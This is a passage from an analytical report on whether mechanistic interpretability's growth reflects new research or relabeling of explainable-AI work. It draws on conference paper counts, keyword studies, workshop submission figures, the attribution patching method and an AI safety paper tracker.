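| Primarily mechanistic interpretability | 41 (17%) | 92 (25%) |
| Primarily feature attribution | 44 (18%) | 59 (16%) |

Feature attribution grew slightly more slowly than explainability research as a whole. If it had kept its 18% share, the later editions would have included about 67 feature attribution papers, 8 more than they did. Even if mechanistic interpretability gained all 8, they would account for less than a sixth of the 51 papers it added.

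The number of papers on feature attribution and the number on mechanistic interpretability both rose at ICML and ICLR. At NeurIPS, feature attribution fell from 21 papers to 14 while mechanistic interpretability rose from 20 to 29, as would happen if papers were being relabeled. Relabeled papers could also have come from other parts of explainable AI. The most common topic was concept-based explanation, which describes a model in terms of concepts people understand. Moshkovitz and colleagues counted sparse autoencoders under this topic, and they suspect that many papers on sparse autoencoders are also labeled mechanistic interpretability.

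These figures also show how much a journal database can miss. The three conferences' 2024 editions included about 61 papers presented as primarily about mechanistic interpretability, whereas Web of Science, which covers far more than three conferences, returned only 23 for the whole year. The language model may have misclassified some of the 61. When Moshkovitz and colleagues answered 25 of the questions themselves, they agreed with it on 22. But at that error rate, almost all the errors would have to inflate the count to explain the gap.

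A smaller check suggests the name spread unevenly between language and vision research. Among explainability papers at ACL 2025, a language conference, 27% were primarily about mechanistic interpretability and 9% about feature attribution. At CVPR 2025, the main computer vision conference, the figures were 8% and 23%. Vision researchers, who are closest to the saliency-map tradition, therefore do not seem to have adopted the name in large numbers, but the CVPR sample was small, at most 79 papers.

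People who apply explainability methods have also largely kept to the older ones. Moshkovitz and colleagues asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project. Twenty-four had used feature attribution and four had used mechanistic interpretability.

### Gradients return as attribution patching

Many explainability researchers kept the older name, but mechanistic researchers adopted one of their main tools, the gradient, which measures how quickly a model's output changes as one number changes. Olah had wanted to set mechanistic interpretability apart from saliency maps, most of which rely on gradients. Gradients returned to the field through attribution patching, a fast approximation of activation patching.

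Activation patching is slow because the model has to run again for every component tested. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, so testing each head at every position in a text of 100 words or word fragments takes 120,000 runs. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, estimates that the faster method can score all of them for about the cost of four runs. It has three steps:

1. The researcher runs the model on a clean prompt, such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", and saves the activations. The model should continue with "Mary".
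2. The researcher runs it on a corrupted prompt, in which Mary gives the bag and the answer should be "John". The researcher saves these activations as well and measures how strongly the model prefers "Mary" to "John".
3. A single backward pass through the corrupted run calculates the gradient of this preference with respect to every activation.

The estimated effect of patching one activation is then:

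*effect ≈ (clean activation − corrupted activation) × gradient*

In an invented example, an activation is 5 in the clean run and 2 in the corrupted run, and its gradient is 0.4. Patching it should raise the preference for "Mary" by about 3 × 0.4 = 1.2. For a component with many activations, the researcher adds up the products. The estimate is exact only if the gradient stays at 0.4 as the activation moves from 2 to 5.

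An older way to make saliency maps, called Gradient × Input, has nearly the same formula:

*importance of a pixel = pixel value × gradient*

Attribution patching applies the older gradient-times-input formula to the model's internal activations, but it multiplies the gradient by the difference in activations between two runs instead of by a single value. Nanda's post also describes a variant for attention that needs only one prompt. It multiplies each attention weight by its gradient, just as the older formula multiplies each pixel by its gradient.

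Nanda developed the method at Anthropic in February and March 2022, and credits Olah with suggesting gradient-based approximations. Olah, who had named the field in contrast to saliency maps, thus helped bring their central technique, gradients, into it. Nanda's post discusses earlier gradient methods and names a favorite, integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a neutral input to the real one. Nanda also writes that nobody seemed to have used gradients to approximate patching before.

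Other researchers then used the method to find circuits. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) uses it to score every connection between a model's components and keeps the highest-scoring ones as the circuit. This fails if the gradient is zero. Earlier researchers had recommended measuring the distance between the model's original output and its output after a change, but that distance is at its minimum before any change, so its gradient is zero and every connection gets a score of zero.

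Attribution patching also inherited the unreliability of gradients. Nanda found it reasonably accurate for small components, such as single attention heads, but poor for large ones, and recommended using it to find candidates to check with activation patching. In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods on 100 pairs of prompts like the one about John and Mary. For the feed-forward layers of GPT-2 Large, the correlation between their results was 0.006, so the approximation was useless there.

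Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also took their solution from explainable AI. Layer-wise relevance propagation divides a model's output among the units of its last layer according to how much each contributed, then repeats this backward through the network. Its rules are designed to keep the total constant and reduce noise. When the researchers used this method in place of ordinary gradients, the correlation rose to 0.956.

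Nanda coauthored that study, which presents the result as a tool for mechanistic interpretability. The researchers adapted an old saliency method to a different problem and tested it against real interventions on the model, so the tool is more than the old method under a new name. If an explainability researcher moves into this kind of work, "migration" describes the change better than "relabeling".

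### Whether mechanistic interpretability is a branch of explainable AI

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka treat mechanistic interpretability as a program within explainable AI. They place it, in that field's usual classification, among the methods that explain a model after training and depend on the model's design. Moshkovitz and colleagues also count it as a kind of explainable AI. *Understanding AI from the Inside* calls it one approach within interpretability and says that scattered research communities "increasingly converged under this term".

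In the 2025 forum post *mech interp is not pre paradigmatic*, Lee Sharkey argues that mechanistic interpretability took almost all its concepts and methods from computational neuroscience and connectionism, an older tradition of modeling the mind with neural networks. Sharkey calls this choice of parent field "pretty subjective" and accepts that one could also see mechanistic interpretability as part of machine learning.

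One commenter objected that this history left out nearly all research on explainable AI. They found it questionable that Olah had coined the name to distance mechanistic interpretability from methods with fundamental weaknesses, because they thought mechanistic methods kept failing in exactly the same ways. They were not surprised by the disappointing results of sparse autoencoders, and asked why the community mostly ignored outside research.

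Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) make a more detailed version of this argument in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*. They compare methods that score inputs with methods that score a model's components, and conclude that the methods differ mainly in what they score, not in technique.

| Technique | Scoring parts of the input | Scoring parts of the model |
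|---|---|---|
| Change something and observe the output | Occlusion, which covers parts of an image with gray squares | Activation patching |
| Calculate gradients | Gradient × Input | Attribution patching |
| Fit a simple linear model to the results of many changes | LIME, which leaves out different parts of the input | COAR, which removes different components |

The two groups also share weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues note that testing every possible change quickly takes too much computation, that results can vary with random settings, and that a method may do well on one measure of quality and badly on another. Separate names may lead researchers to solve the same problem twice or overlook a known failure. Relevance propagation supports this, since it improved attribution patching but dates from 2015, well before Nanda's project.

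Himabindu Lakkaraju, one of the coauthors, was already publishing on feature attribution in 2021. She is an explainability researcher engaging with mechanistic interpretability without relabeling earlier work, since the paper uses separate names for the two fields and argues for closer ties between them.

Zhang and colleagues also consider the objection that separate development has given each field its own aims and standards and made it easier for researchers to compare a method with related ones. For example, researchers who score components can learn from work on pruning, which removes unneeded parts of a network. Zhang and colleagues accept this benefit but think it is compatible with a shared framework.

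In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, the philosophers Kästner and Crook (2024) argue that mechanistic interpretability and explainable AI differ more deeply. They describe explainable AI as a "divide-and-conquer" strategy in which researchers choose a method to answer a particular person's question in a particular situation. They think mechanistic researchers study a trained model as biologists study an organism, combining many methods to find out how its parts work together.

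CLIP, a model that matches images with text, may classify an apple as a phone if someone sticks a label reading "phone" on it. A saliency map can show that the label mattered but not why. Researchers who looked inside the model found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which explains the mistake and helps predict similar ones.

This is a good argument for a difference in aims, but it covers only part of the research now called mechanistic. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka say that most current research addresses only parts of the goal of reverse-engineering a network, such as locating particular features. The shared techniques in the table are therefore most relevant to these narrower studies, while Kästner and Crook's defense applies to projects that combine several methods to explain the whole model.

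Kästner and Crook urge explainability researchers to take up the mechanistic approach. Anyone who followed that advice would have moved into mechanistic interpretability, not relabeled earlier work.

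## Keyword counts at five AI conferences

Much mechanistic interpretability research appears at AI conferences, which journal databases cover poorly. In *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Khanbayov and Kurban tracked the topics of 80,814 papers accepted from 2017 to 2025 at five leading conferences: ACL (language), CVPR (vision), and ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS (general machine learning). They wanted to know whether AI topics grow gradually or in sudden jumps, and they list mechanistic interpretability among those that may be about to jump.

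### How the papers got their topics

Khanbayov and Kurban first ran each paper's title and any keywords its authors supplied through KeyBERT, a program that finds the phrases in a text closest in meaning to the whole text. They then merged different forms of the same term by matching these phrases to a fixed vocabulary for each conference.

Merging variants of a keyword matters because authors rarely agree on one form. Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2026 Venue Overview* lists "Large Language Models" 1,053 times among authors' keywords, "LLM" 726 times, "Large Language Model" 459 times and "LLMs" 329 times. Khanbayov and Kurban also leave some variants unmerged, with separate entries for "large language model" and "large language models" in their ranking of topics. For 2025 they report about 1,296 papers under the label "large language models", but nearly three times as many, 3,720, with any keyword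 that contains "language model".

### Adjusting for the growth of the conferences

The five conferences accepted many more papers in 2025 than in 2023, so a topic could grow considerably just by keeping its share.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Growth, 2023 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All papers | 12,121 | 14,399 | 19,800 | 1.6-fold |
| Mechanistic interpretability papers | 13 | 27 | 100 | 7.7-fold |
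| Mechanistic interpretability papers per 10,000 | 10.7 | 18.8 | 50.5 | 4.7-fold |

If mechanistic interpretability had kept its 2023 share of accepted papers, the conferences would have accepted about 21 papers on it in 2025 instead of 100. Most of the increase therefore came from its rising share.

The total for ACL looks too high. Khanbayov and Kurban say they included only main-track papers, but they count 4,547 for ACL 2025, whose main conference accepted 1,699. This hardly affects the result. The share rises 4.5-fold if ACL is left out, and 4.1-fold if only ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS are counted.

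The low starting count is a bigger problem. With five more mechanistic papers in 2023, the share would have risen 3.4-fold instead of 4.7-fold. The method may also miss early papers. Khanbayov and Kurban report that the topic "reasoning" first appeared in 2024, with 47 papers, and grew to 216 in 2025. Researchers were studying reasoning before 2024, so the program may have recorded earlier papers under longer phrases, such as "commonsense reasoning". If it did something similar with early mechanistic papers, some of their measured growth comes from how the program labeled them.

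### Why this is still a label-based count

Dividing by the number of papers corrects for conference size but not for wider use of the term "mechanistic interpretability". The topics come from titles and keywords, where authors choose how to present their work, so a group can still raise the count by changing its keyword from "probing" to "mechanistic interpretability".

The count also misses many papers whose authors call them mechanistic. For 2024, Khanbayov and Kurban found 27 across all five conferences, fewer than half of the roughly 61 that Moshkovitz and colleagues found at three of them.

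People who search for such papers by hand use many more terms. Alice Rigg skimmed about 4,000 titles to compile a public list of ICLR 2025 submissions related to interpretability. Rigg also searched for "mechanistic interpretability" and nine other terms, including "feature", "sparse" and "sae" (sparse autoencoder). A paper on sparse autoencoders that doesn't include the field's name could appear on Rigg's list but not in the conference count.

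### Whether an older topic declined

Khanbayov and Kurban remark that no analogous topic declined as mechanistic interpretability grew. This is hard to check because they do not list the topics they compared or say what counts as a decline.

A growing topic can also lose papers to a new label without shrinking, even if it is not very large. The conferences grew by 37.5% between 2024 and 2025, so an older topic with 200 papers in 2024 would have needed 275 in 2025 to keep its share. If authors had labeled 73 of those 275 papers mechanistic instead, that would have accounted for the entire increase in mechanistic papers that year, and the older topic would still have had 202. Explainability was large enough for this. The later conference editions that Moshkovitz and colleagues examined had 278 explainability papers that were not primarily mechanistic.

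A proper test would choose the older labels in advance, merge the variants of each, and track each label's share of papers, starting before the term "mechanistic interpretability" spread. There are four obvious candidates, each with its own difficulty.

| Older label | Variants to merge | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Probing | "probe", "linear probe", "diagnostic classifier" | Authors may list only a broader keyword, such as "interpretability" |
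| Attention analysis | "attention heads", "attention visualization" | "Attention" alone usually refers to a model's design |
| BERT | "BERT", "BERTology" | The label declines as researchers switch to newer models |
| Explainability | "explainable AI", "XAI", "saliency" | The topic is so large that it can lose many papers unnoticed |

The study's text and tables contain no yearly figures for any of these labels. Khanbayov and Kurban have released their code and data, which they describe as including each paper's topic labels, conference and year. Others could use these to run the test, at least for the labels that remained after the merging.

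*Learning representations of learning representations* (González-Márquez and Kobak, 2024) provides another possible source, a dataset of 24,445 papers submitted to ICLR from 2017 to 2024. It includes rejected papers and the keywords authors gave their own papers. In its table of frequent keywords, "interpretability" appears 356 times, "attention" 183, "explainability" 131 and "explainable ai" 92. Neither "probing" nor "mechanistic interpretability" is in the table. If few authors ever used "probing" as a keyword, its count could not have fallen much, so a flat count would be almost no evidence about relabeling.

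Keyword shares can also mislead if the set of papers used to calculate them changes from year to year. *FutureLens* (2026), a study of topic trends in scholarly papers, describes a topic that fell from 55% to 40% of papers with available references, but by only 2.4 percentage points among all papers. The two declines differ because references became available for more papers over the period. The five-conference series could be similarly distorted if authors' keywords were available for more papers in some years than in others.

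#### Reading a decline

Even a real decline can be hard to interpret. At ACL, the topic "pre-trained language models" peaked in 2021. Khanbayov and Kurban say the broader label for large language models then absorbed it. Relabeling should produce this pattern, but many researchers had also switched to different models.

At CVPR, the number of papers on neural radiance fields, a method for reconstructing 3D scenes, peaked at 31 in 2023. Khanbayov and Kurban, who compiled the figures, link the later fall to diffusion models in one passage and to 3D Gaussian splatting, a newer way to represent scenes, in another. Both explanations may be partly right, but the falling count can't show which topics the researchers moved to.

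Karimov, Ostarkov and colleagues (2026), in *Drift Inspector*, tested more carefully for declining topics at EMNLP, another NLP conference. They sampled 748 papers from each year from 2020 to 2025, so the conference's growth could not affect each topic's share. A language model turned each abstract into a few statements of the paper's contributions, leaving out background and motivation. A clustering program grouped similar statements from all six years. The researchers measured a topic by the share of papers with at least one statement in its group. A paper that mentions parsing (working out a sentence's grammatical structure) only as motivation would not count as a parsing paper.

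The share of papers contributing to parsing fell from 5.1% in 2020 to 3.2%, 1.6%, 1.6%, 0.8% and 0.1% in the following years. Because the decline was spread over several years, one unusual conference is unlikely to have caused it. The decline was one of 15 main shifts, all of which kept their direction when Karimov and colleagues used another language model to extract the statements or changed the clustering settings.

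Parsing research had not disappeared, however. Karimov and colleagues found the remaining parsing statements scattered among neighboring groups and among statements that fit no group. The share of statements that fit no group rose from 31–34% in 2020–2022 to 42% in 2025. Probing could likewise seem to decline if it became a routine step in papers about other topics.

They also compared papers that mention BERT with papers that mention large language models. The remaining BERT papers concentrate on checking claims and on biomedical text. Many of the papers that mention BERT were probably never about interpretability, so a falling count for "BERT" would be a poor measure of what happened to BERTology.

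The same approach could measure relabeling more directly. Researchers could group papers by their contributions, select those that report probing results, and calculate what share use the term "mechanistic" each year. If that share rose while the group stayed the same size, researchers would be applying the name to an existing kind of work. The cost is low, since Karimov and colleagues have already processed 80,144 abstracts from the ACL Anthology, the main archive of NLP papers, and estimate the commercial price at about $40. But abstracts leave out many methods, so the count would miss some probing experiments.

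The denominator could also be a fixed submission category, such as the interpretability track that Mosbach and colleagues counted. The forum post *ICLR 2026 Submission Storm* reports that 689 of 19,658 submissions (3.5%) chose explainable AI as their primary area. The share of such papers that use the mechanistic label, calculated for several years, would roughly show how widely the label has been adopted. It would still miss interpretability papers submitted under language models or safety.

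### The broader keyword "interpretability"

The study's closest thing to a test for decline is its count of the broader keyword "interpretability", which in its best year from 2023 to 2025 reached 4.4 times its 2022 level. Only 30 of the 223 topics Khanbayov and Kurban tested at least tripled. The conferences grew 2.3-fold between 2022 and 2025, so the keyword's share must have risen at least 1.9-fold.

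This is evidence against pure renaming within the field. Khanbayov and Kurban do not say whether a paper tagged "mechanistic interpretability" also counts toward "interpretability", but the conclusion is similar either way. If the topics are counted separately, renaming would have lowered the "interpretability" count, but it rose. If "interpretability" includes the newer topic, renaming would have left its count unchanged, but it grew faster than the conferences.

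The "interpretability" keyword could still have gained papers that would previously have used other keywords. An author who wrote "explainability" in 2022 might write "interpretability" in 2025 for the same kind of study. In the ICLR keywords, "explainability" and "explainable ai" together appear 223 times, compared with 356 for "interpretability". If all 223 had changed to "interpretability", that keyword would have become about 1.6 times as common, which is less than the 1.9-fold rise in its share. This suggests that the switch can't explain the whole rise, but the estimate is rough because it combines eight years of submissions to one conference.

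It is harder to rule out that some of the growth comes from kinds of papers that previously used neither name. Authors can list several keywords, so they can add "interpretability" to a paper on fairness or network pruning without changing its main subject. When González-Márquez and Kobak sorted papers into topics, they gave priority to rarer keywords and assigned only 177 papers to interpretability. About half of the papers with that keyword evidently had another keyword that put them in a different topic. The growth of "interpretability" is unlikely to come entirely from researchers swapping one name for another within the field, but the keyword counts don't show how many of the additional papers are new research on model internals.

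### The forecast for 2027

Khanbayov and Kurban expect mechanistic interpretability to grow less steeply but for longer than most fast-rising topics, and say it could reach 300 to 500 papers a year by 2027. Their forecast uses the unadjusted series, so it combines growth of the conferences, growth of the research and wider use of the name.

If the five conferences grow as much from 2025 to 2027 as they did from 2023 to 2025, they will accept about 32,300 papers. Mechanistic interpretability would account for about 163 of them if it kept its 2025 share. For it to reach 300 to 500 papers, that share would have to grow to between 1.8 and 3.1 times its 2025 level.

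Faster conference growth would make the forecast easier to meet. ICLR accepted 5,357 papers in 2026, up from 3,704 in 2025 (ICLR, 2026). If all five conferences grew at that rate for two years and the share of mechanistic papers stayed the same, they would accept about 209 mechanistic papers, more than two-thirds of the way to the lower end of the forecast.

Conference growth also affects the record of similar predictions. Khanbayov and Kurban used data up to 2022 to flag 71 topics that seemed ready to surge, which they defined as at least tripling the 2022 count by 2025. A topic with a constant share would have grown 2.3-fold by 2025, so a topic could triple by raising its share by only about a third. The measure therefore depends on the growth of the field, although Khanbayov and Kurban argue that comparing each topic with its own earlier count avoids this.

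Even with this help, only 19 of the 71 flagged topics (27%) tripled. Mechanistic interpretability would have to at least triple from 100 papers to reach the forecast range. The field met stricter criteria than those 71 topics, including growth of at least 3.5-fold in the latest year, but Khanbayov and Kurban report no success rate for those criteria. Choosing topics for rapid recent growth also favors those whose latest count was unusually high by chance.

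Whether the forecast comes true will depend heavily on how papers are counted. PIRA Blog's *What ICLR 2026 Is Really About* (2026), which uses rough and overlapping categories, places 415 of that conference's posters on language models under "mechanistic interpretability / representation analysis". By that broader label, ICLR alone reached the predicted range a year early.

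## Submissions to the mechanistic interpretability workshops

Submissions to workshops named after the field can also indicate its growth. The first academic workshop on mechanistic interpretability, held at the machine learning conference ICML in July 2024, received over 140 submissions. The third, at ICML in July 2026, received about 800.

### Submissions, acceptances and attendance

| | ICML 2024 | NeurIPS 2025 | ICML 2026 |
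|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions | Over 140 | | About 800 |
| Accepted papers | 93 | | A little under 200 |
| Attendance | | Over 600 | |

The 2024 figures come from the organizers' websites. Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) gives the number of submissions to the first workshop, in 2024, and Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2024) gives the number of accepted papers. The 2026 figures are rounder and less well documented. The organizers wrote their April call and ICML description before they had any submissions to count. Conflicting acceptance rates for 2026 circulated, but about 800 submissions and a little under 200 acceptances imply a rate just below 25%, compared with at most 66% in 2024.

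Submissions therefore grew about 5.7-fold in two years, while accepted papers only doubled. The rounding matters little, since 700 submissions would mean fivefold growth and 900 would mean 6.4-fold. The choice between counting submissions and counting acceptances matters much more, because acceptances depend on how many posters the organizers could fit into one day as well as on how many papers people wanted to present.

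Lee and Arcuschin Moreno give an attendance figure for 2025 but no submission count. Attendance can't substitute for the missing count, because many people attend a workshop without submitting anything. In 2024 the organizers invited people from all backgrounds, with or without research experience.

ICML itself also grew quickly. Its main conference received about 9,500 submissions in 2024. Heidelberg University's *ICML 2026* (2026) reports 23,918 for 2026, 2.5 times as many. If the workshop had grown at the same rate, it would have received about 350 submissions in 2026. It received 2.3 times that number, so the growth specific to mechanistic interpretability was 2.3-fold, less than half of the workshop's total 5.7-fold growth.

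The number of submissions also doesn't measure the number of researchers, because one person can contribute to several papers. *NeurIPS 2025* (2025), a blog post about that year's conference, reports that its author presented three papers at the mechanistic interpretability workshop. As a hypothetical example, if the number of research groups tripled from 100 to 300 and the average number of papers per group rose from 1.4 to 2.7, submissions would grow almost sixfold, from 140 to about 800. Nobody has published the number of distinct authors for either ICML workshop, which would show how much of the growth came from additional researchers.

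### Three calls for papers

Submissions could have risen without any new research being done if the organizers had opened the workshop to more kinds of work. Their calls for papers show what they were willing to consider. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) published a call in July and a reminder in August. The 2026 call is *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, 2026).

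| Clause | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Reverse-engineering a network's algorithms into mechanisms people can understand | Analyzing a model's weights and activations to understand its behavior | How neural networks function |
| What a paper must do | Argue convincingly that it moves the field forward | Argue convincingly that it furthers the field, by helping people use internal states to understand networks | Address any aspect of mechanistic interpretability |
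| Range of contributions | Techniques, applications and basic science, but also negative results, software, datasets, tutorials and position papers | "An expansive view" of what furthers the field | Methods, tools, applications, evaluations and theory |
| Papers under review elsewhere | Allowed | Allowed, including papers under review at NeurIPS | Allowed, including papers under review at NeurIPS |
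| Papers already accepted elsewhere | Not allowed if a peer-reviewed conference or journal had accepted them | Not mentioned in the July or August announcement | Allowed if ICML's main conference had accepted them |

The definition of mechanistic interpretability became looser with each call for papers, but the test for submissions hardly changed. In 2024 the organizers were already willing to consider anything for which the authors could make a convincing case, and in announcing the workshop they also welcomed research on model internals that was not "traditional" mechanistic interpretability. A group with a good probing paper could have submitted it in any of the three years, so the wording of the calls explains little of the growth.

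Attitudes toward probing may have changed more than the submission rules. In the 2024 call, the organizers asked where mechanistic interpretability is useful "in a fair comparison with e.g. linear probing". They also described representation engineering, which reads and controls a model's behavior through its activations, as a "non-mechanistic" baseline to beat. They thus accepted papers about these methods but treated the methods as competitors to mechanistic interpretability. In July 2026, a forum user cited that year's workshop posters as evidence that people now call linear probes mechanistic. Authors who didn't submit in 2024 because they thought their work didn't belong could have submitted in 2026 under nearly the same rules.

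The one clear change in the rules is that papers that had already been accepted could be submitted to the 2026 workshop. For example, Xue and Andrzejak's *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*, which Heidelberg University announced as a highlighted paper at ICML 2026, was eligible, but the 2024 rule would have excluded it.

This change probably accounts for only a small part of the increase in submissions. By Moshkovitz and colleagues' count, ICML and ICLR together accepted only about 32 papers in 2024 that were primarily about mechanistic interpretability. Even if ICML alone accepted 100 such papers in 2026 and all of them were also submitted to the workshop, they would make up less than a sixth of the roughly 660 additional submissions.

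### Papers that several venues count

All three workshops let authors submit papers under review elsewhere, and the 2024 and 2026 workshops were explicitly non-archival, so presenting a paper there does not count as publishing it. Authors therefore risk little by submitting. They can send a manuscript to both NeurIPS and the workshop in May, get a second set of reviews, and still publish the paper at NeurIPS if NeurIPS accepts it.

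This makes the number of submissions high in every year, but a rule that stays the same can't explain growth unless more authors use it. More may have used it over time, because a first workshop is little known and a third has a mailing list and a reputation. The 2024 rules also allowed papers that had appeared at other workshops. If the later organizers kept this rule, authors rejected from the 2025 workshop could have resubmitted the same manuscript in May 2026.

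Double counting also weakens comparisons between growth figures. A paper submitted to the workshop in 2024 and published at ICLR in 2025 would add to both the workshop's total and the keyword counts at the five conferences. If both series rise, some of the increase may come from the same papers, so their agreement is weaker evidence of growth than it seems.

A backlog of unpublished work is less likely to explain the 2026 figure. Authors had 15 months between the first and second submission deadlines but less than nine between the second and third. If researchers had been saving papers for a suitable venue, the 2025 workshop should have received most of them.

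#### Papers that might have gone elsewhere

A new workshop can also attract papers that would otherwise have gone to older ones. The most obvious source is BlackboxNLP, the NLP interpretability community's workshop. Its 2025 *Call for Papers* listed mechanistic interpretability, probing and saliency as suitable topics, so many papers could have gone to either workshop.

In 2024, the BlackboxNLP workshop received 91 submissions and accepted 35 full papers and 18 extended abstracts. In 2025 it accepted 28 full papers. The drop is consistent with authors leaving for the mechanistic workshop, but seven papers are too few to show a trend, and the organizers may have been stricter. Even if all 91 submissions from 2024 had moved to the mechanistic workshop by 2026, they would have accounted for only 14% of its increase in submissions. Authors could also submit the same work to both workshops, because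 BlackboxNLP accepts extended abstracts of papers that have appeared elsewhere.

Other venues took papers that could have gone to the mechanistic workshop. ICML 2025 had no workshop in the series, but it had one on "actionable interpretability", whose listed posters include *MIB: A Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark*. At NeurIPS 2025, a workshop called CogInterp ran on the same day as the mechanistic one. In the NeurIPS program, CogInterp's organizers place their subject between tests of a model's behavior and mechanistic interpretability. A count of submissions to the mechanistic workshop omits papers sent only to these other workshops, so it can understate the amount of research as well as overstate it.

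### How much could be older work

Work can be relabeled as mechanistic interpretability by being submitted to a workshop, with no change to the paper itself. A group that had always called its work probing could keep that name, submit to the workshop and be counted in the field's growth. None of the five papers that won prizes or honorable mentions in 2024 has "mechanistic" in its title.

The older communities produce enough papers for relabeling to matter. ACL, EMNLP and their Findings may have published about 400 interpretability papers in 2025, a rough estimate based on ACL's track share. Moshkovitz and colleagues' figures imply that recent editions of three machine learning conferences included another 278 explainability papers that were not primarily mechanistic. The total of about 680 is close to the workshop's 660 additional submissions, so relabeling could explain the whole increase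 only if nearly all of these papers, or a similar number of unpublished ones, had gone to the workshop. That is hard to believe, but a third of them would have supplied about 220 submissions.

The organizers seem to have wanted established researchers to take part. In their 2024 call they complained that industry and academia were working in "relatively disparate circles", each with its own notation and terminology, and said they hoped to bring the two together. Naomi Saphra sat on the panel that year. NeurIPS's 2025 program lists Sarah Wiegreffe, Saphra's coauthor on the history of the term, as an organizer. Been Kim of Google DeepMind, known for concept-based explanations of image classifiers, gave a keynote. These researchers' presence made it easier for colleagues from NLP interpretability and explainable AI to see the workshop as a place for their own work, though speakers and organizers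 are not a representative sample of the people who submit papers.

The 2024 organizers instead attributed the field's growth to introductory guides, coding tutorials and free software, which make it easier for newcomers to contribute. If they are right, the growth came from new researchers rather than relabeled work. The explanation is plausible, but the organizers had a stake in it because one of them, Neel Nanda, had written some of these materials. They also gave no figures for how many authors were new to the field.

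### Too broad or too popular

In June 2026, when the organizers were due to announce their decisions, some people argued that mechanistic interpretability had become too broad a subject for a workshop. Workshops are meant to be small and focused. In its call for proposals, NeurIPS (2025) describes them as an informal setting for discussing work in progress, and says good ones help to "crystallize common problems". A subject defined as the study of how neural networks function may not have many common problems. The researchers also disagree about their aims, and Lee and Arcuschin Moreno planned the 2026 program partly around the debate between "pragmatic" and "ambitious" approaches.

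The other explanation is that demand had outgrown the format. The 2024 schedule had two one-hour poster sessions for 93 papers. With the same schedule in 2026, each session would have had nearly 100 posters, and three-quarters of the submissions still wouldn't have fit.

ICML's growth supports the second explanation. If the workshop had kept the same subject and grown only as fast as the conference, it would have drawn about 350 submissions. At the 2024 acceptance rate, the organizers would have accepted about 230 of them, which is more than they accepted in 2026. The workshop would have become overcrowded even without a broader subject. But 350 is fewer than half of the 800 submissions, so a broader subject could still have contributed to the rest.

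Sorting the accepted papers by method would help separate the two explanations. If circuits and sparse autoencoders make up about the same share of papers in 2026 as in 2024, the workshop has mostly attracted more of the same research. If the share of papers on steering (editing a model's activations to change its behavior) and probing has risen sharply, the subject has broadened. Only a rise in older methods such as probing would suggest relabeling, and even then the authors might be newcomers.

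Sorting the papers by title alone would be unreliable. Among the 2024 prize papers, *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* is clearly about circuits, and a paper on measuring progress in "dictionary learning" belongs with sparse autoencoders, which are a form of dictionary learning. *InversionView* is harder to place. Its subtitle describes a "general-purpose method for reading information from neural activations". Probes are also used for this, but it isn't clear from the title whether the method involves one. The mix of accepted papers also depends on how selective the workshops were. The organizers turned down at least a third of the submissions in 2024 and about three-quarters in 2026, so a change in the mix could reflect stricter selection, a change in what researchers submitted, or both.

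## Conference papers sorted by a language model

A language model can sort thousands of abstracts by subject and recognize interpretability research even when the field's name doesn't appear. The AI Safety Research Tracker, a public dataset released in July 2026, used this approach to give an overview of AI safety research at three leading machine learning conferences. Interpretability was the largest part of that research.

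### How the tracker works

The tracker covers the 55,794 papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted from 2019 to 2026, except for NeurIPS 2026, which had not yet taken place. The sorting has three steps:

1. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a language model, reads each paper's title and abstract and puts the paper in one of four classes.
2. Each paper classed as AI safety then gets one of 17 subdomains, such as interpretability or monitoring, and a score on a seven-point rubric for how centrally it addresses safety.
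3. For the safety papers only, a program searches the full text for the names of safety organizations, training programs and funders. A language model checks whether each match is an affiliation, an acknowledgment or just a mention.

| Class | Invented example |
|---|---|
| AI safety (frontier and misalignment) | Tracing how a language model comes to deceive its user |
| Truthfulness, reliability and explainable AI | Saliency maps for a program that reads X-rays |
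| Ethics and fairness | Testing whether a hiring model treats men and women differently |
| General capabilities | A faster way to train language models |

The model classed 2,328 papers (4.2%) as AI safety. Of these, 657 were about interpretability, well ahead of alignment training with 457.

| Year | Classed as safety | All accepted papers | Safety papers per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 33 |
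| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 71 |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 66 |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 96 |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 153 |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 415 |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 607 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 834 |

The team's summary gives only a combined total for interpretability, 657 papers, but the other figures put a lower limit on its growth. Adversarial robustness, which concerns inputs designed to fool a model, was the largest subdomain from 2020 to 2022. Those three years had a total of 105 safety papers, so at most 52 were about interpretability. Even if all nine safety papers from 2019 were also about interpretability, at most 61 of the 657 appeared before 2023.

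Interpretability papers classed as safety rose from at most 38 per 10,000 accepted papers in 2019–2022 to at least 150 per 10,000 in 2023–2026. This is almost a fourfold increase after adjusting for the growth of the conferences, and the true increase is probably larger.

### Why the label still matters

The tracker comes closer to counting papers by content than the keyword study of five conferences, *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, because a paper can qualify without containing a particular keyword. The tracker also applies the same rules to papers from 2019 and 2026. Moshkovitz and colleagues also used a language model, but asked it whether a paper "claims" to be primarily about mechanistic interpretability, so their figures measure how researchers describe their own work.

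However, the tracker's first step separates safety from explainable AI partly by a paper's purpose. Consider a paper that uses probes to study how a language model represents grammar. The classifier may put it under general capabilities or explainable AI if the abstract presents the work as a contribution to linguistics, but may count it as safety if the abstract presents the same experiment as a step toward the mechanistic interpretability of advanced models. The team acknowledges that the boundary between safety and the neighboring classes is fuzzy.

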